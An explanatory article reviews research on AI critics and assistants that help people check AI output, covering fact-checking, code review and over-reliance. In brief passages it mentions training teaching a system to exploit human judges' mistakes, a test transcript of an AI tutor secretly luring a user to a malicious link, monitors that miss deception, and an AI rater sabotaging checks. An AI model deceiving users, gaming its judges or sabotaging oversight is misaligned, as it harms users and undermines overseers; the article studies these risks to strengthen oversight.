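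## AI assistants that help people check AI output

AI companies pay people to judge their systems' answers, then train the systems to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only if the judges can recognize a bad answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warn that training can teach a system to exploit mistakes that judges make repeatedly.

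Work at OpenAI in 2024 also showed how much human judges miss. Researchers ran an AI critic on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, that person found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers, but that is useful in itself. OpenAI's earlier paper *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read AI-written critiques.

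An assistant of this kind is a diagnostic aid, but it differs from a cockpit alarm. It gives reasons, which can persuade people even when the reasons are wrong. Its accuracy varies widely from case to case, and on average it may be more accurate than the person it helps. It can also supply evidence the person has not seen, such as web pages, whereas participants in the experiments behind the 70% figure already had all the aid's data.

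### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several forms of help. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

The AI rater, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer.

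The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when a majority vote decided each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority votes were right 71.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help on these difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table compares two of them with individuals working alone:

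| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row, not published. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also led people to follow wrong answers. A verdict alone caused a smaller drop in accuracy that was not statistically significant. Seeing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor misled people, perhaps because the text was so long that they ignored it.

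People followed the AI's mistakes despite on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The full output still lowered their accuracy just as much on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Evidence was the only one of the nine forms that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but with so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. Among people who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%. This difference was not significant.

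Jain and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rater. The AI rated the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, and was right about 92% of the time. People rated the other 280 by majority vote. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the search results and evidence. Both combinations were more accurate than the AI alone, but the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on.

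Practice may explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with more practised raters, individuals working alone scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with confidence scores reduced their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work between the AI and people gave 90.3% accuracy when the people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence.

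### An assistant on both sides of the floor

This assistant's average score is far above the 70% threshold, but it scored well below 70% on the sentences that reached people. A designer who checked only the average would miss this, because most of the AI's successes came on sentences that people never saw. Anyone who routes hard cases to people needs to measure the assistant on those cases.

Even there, 70% was a poor guide. Among the less practised raters, the full output without confidence scores raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the assistant would break even if the AI were right about 53% of the time, so the AI's actual accuracy of 60.5% was slightly above the crossover point. For the practised raters, the version with confidence scores was below the crossover point. The raters had become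 more accurate while the assistant stayed the same, which raises the minimum AI accuracy needed to break even in the formula from Berger and colleagues.

The reliability of the AI's verdict matters much less when people see only the evidence it found. Its search can find the right page even if it draws the wrong conclusion from it. This also fits Amin and colleagues' model, in which a weak source can help if it adds information the person lacks.

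People still have to read the evidence, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The DeepMind raters probably did read the quoted evidence, since they spent much longer on each sentence when they had it. An organization with thousands of answers to check might prefer to spend that extra time on a second rater.

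### When confidence is a poor guide

In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including Jain, published *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested a wider range of tasks. The questions covered science, reading comprehension, fact-finding and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for majority votes of crowd workers.

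On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, it was right only 37.7% of the time. Yet people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when the researchers showed them its two most likely answers with brief explanations. The AI's accuracy falls below any version of the 70% threshold, but that threshold comes largely from yes-or-no judgements, where guessing is right half the time. Many of these questions had several options or required a written answer, so an assistant could be wrong more than half the time and still be more accurate than its user.

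People adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones, so they were not good at telling the two apart. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, the usual term in AI research for over-dependence. But wrong suggestions did not lower people's accuracy on average. Where the AI was wrong, people scored 19.3% alone and 24.6% with its help, a difference that could easily be chance. They had few correct answers to lose, unlike the DeepMind raters, who, working without the AI, were right on 61.5% of the items it got wrong. The average hides some harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions in the larger set, most unaided people were right but most aided people chose a wrong answer.

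In this study, sending low-confidence cases to people raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. These tasks are the closest to what a human overseer might have to do, and a system that sends people only the uncertain cases would miss deception that the AI confidently overlooked.

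Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people mainly about those where the AI was unsure. This helped with multi-step fact-finding, but it failed on every low-confidence deception case. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The system split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

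People and the AI tended to catch different kinds of deception. In the tutoring transcripts, people noticed social manipulation, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as disguised links. Assigning cases to people or the AI by type of threat might therefore work better than assigning them by confidence, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

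### The option to say "I don't know"

A person who cannot judge an answer can say so, and someone better qualified can then take the case. AI advice may make people less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

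In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when nothing depended on accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right. One experiment measured confidence, which rose from an average of 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it on a 100-point scale.

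Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. They asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

These experiments did not test an assistant that is usually right, and with only six questions, people had little chance to learn that this assistant was not usually right. The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiments got feedback after every trial, and a useless aid did not make them less accurate. But people who check AI output often get no feedback. One possible safeguard is to have them record a judgement, which could be "I can't tell", before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite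 earlier experiments in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-dependence.

### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

An AI assistant can improve a person's work and still leave the two together less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is close to the Cohen's d that Rein and colleagues used.

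Human–AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 on average. Only this comparison bears on the crossover point, and it puts the typical aid in these experiments well above that point. The pairs did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

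One set of experiments in the analysis used an AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI helped in both cases, but people using it outperformed the AI alone only on the bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

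The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and newer ones outperform people on more tasks. If only accuracy mattered, it would be better to leave the person out of those tasks. Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved, including the risk that an AI rater deliberately sabotages the checking.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers increasingly have to check AI-written code, and AI tools help them. OpenAI's 2024 critic was an early example. To test it, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code. The critic caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist.

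Contractors who started with the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working without the critic. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, but more than unaided contractors. According to OpenAI, other reviewers preferred the aided reviews to the unaided ones more than 60% of the time.

The researchers could make the critic write longer reviews, which included more real bugs but also more false ones, much like lowering an alarm's threshold. They did not know which balance between real and false bugs would help people most.

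Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that accepts more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They reason that programmers will stop using a tool that wastes their time. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, its expected value is:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

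A comment is therefore worth showing when:

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 5 minutes. A comment about a bug that would waste five hours is worth showing if it has more than a 5% chance of being right, while a comment that would save only 12 minutes needs at least an 88% chance. This minimum applies to positive predictive value, the share of comments that are right, and it depends almost entirely on how much time a correct comment would save.

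The formula does not count the harm a missed bug does when programmers take a lack of comments as approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn about this kind of complacency. Their tool commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself, so nearly two thirds received no comments. The agent and the tool use the same underlying model, so the tool could miss the same bugs the agent does.

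Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments, which suggests the comments are useful but does not show whether people catch more of the serious bugs with the tool than without it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study of this with expert developers. AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews also redirected their attention, which might explain why the extra problems they found were minor. False alarms are another problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

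Explanations do not necessarily help programmers judge AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's result meets some condition. One example was meant to check whether a list contained two numbers close together, but it wrongly ignored pairs of equal numbers.

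The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgements. Those rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. AI-written explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, yet made programmers more confident than no explanation did. The researchers deliberately included many faulty explanations, so the experiment shows the effect bad explanations can have but not how often they occur.

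An organization can test its own reviewers by planting known bugs, as OpenAI did, and having people look for them with and without the assistant. The sample should also include correct code, or the test will reward people who reject everything. Planted bugs are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, since McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to spot and usually more serious than the bugs people had already caught in AI-written code.
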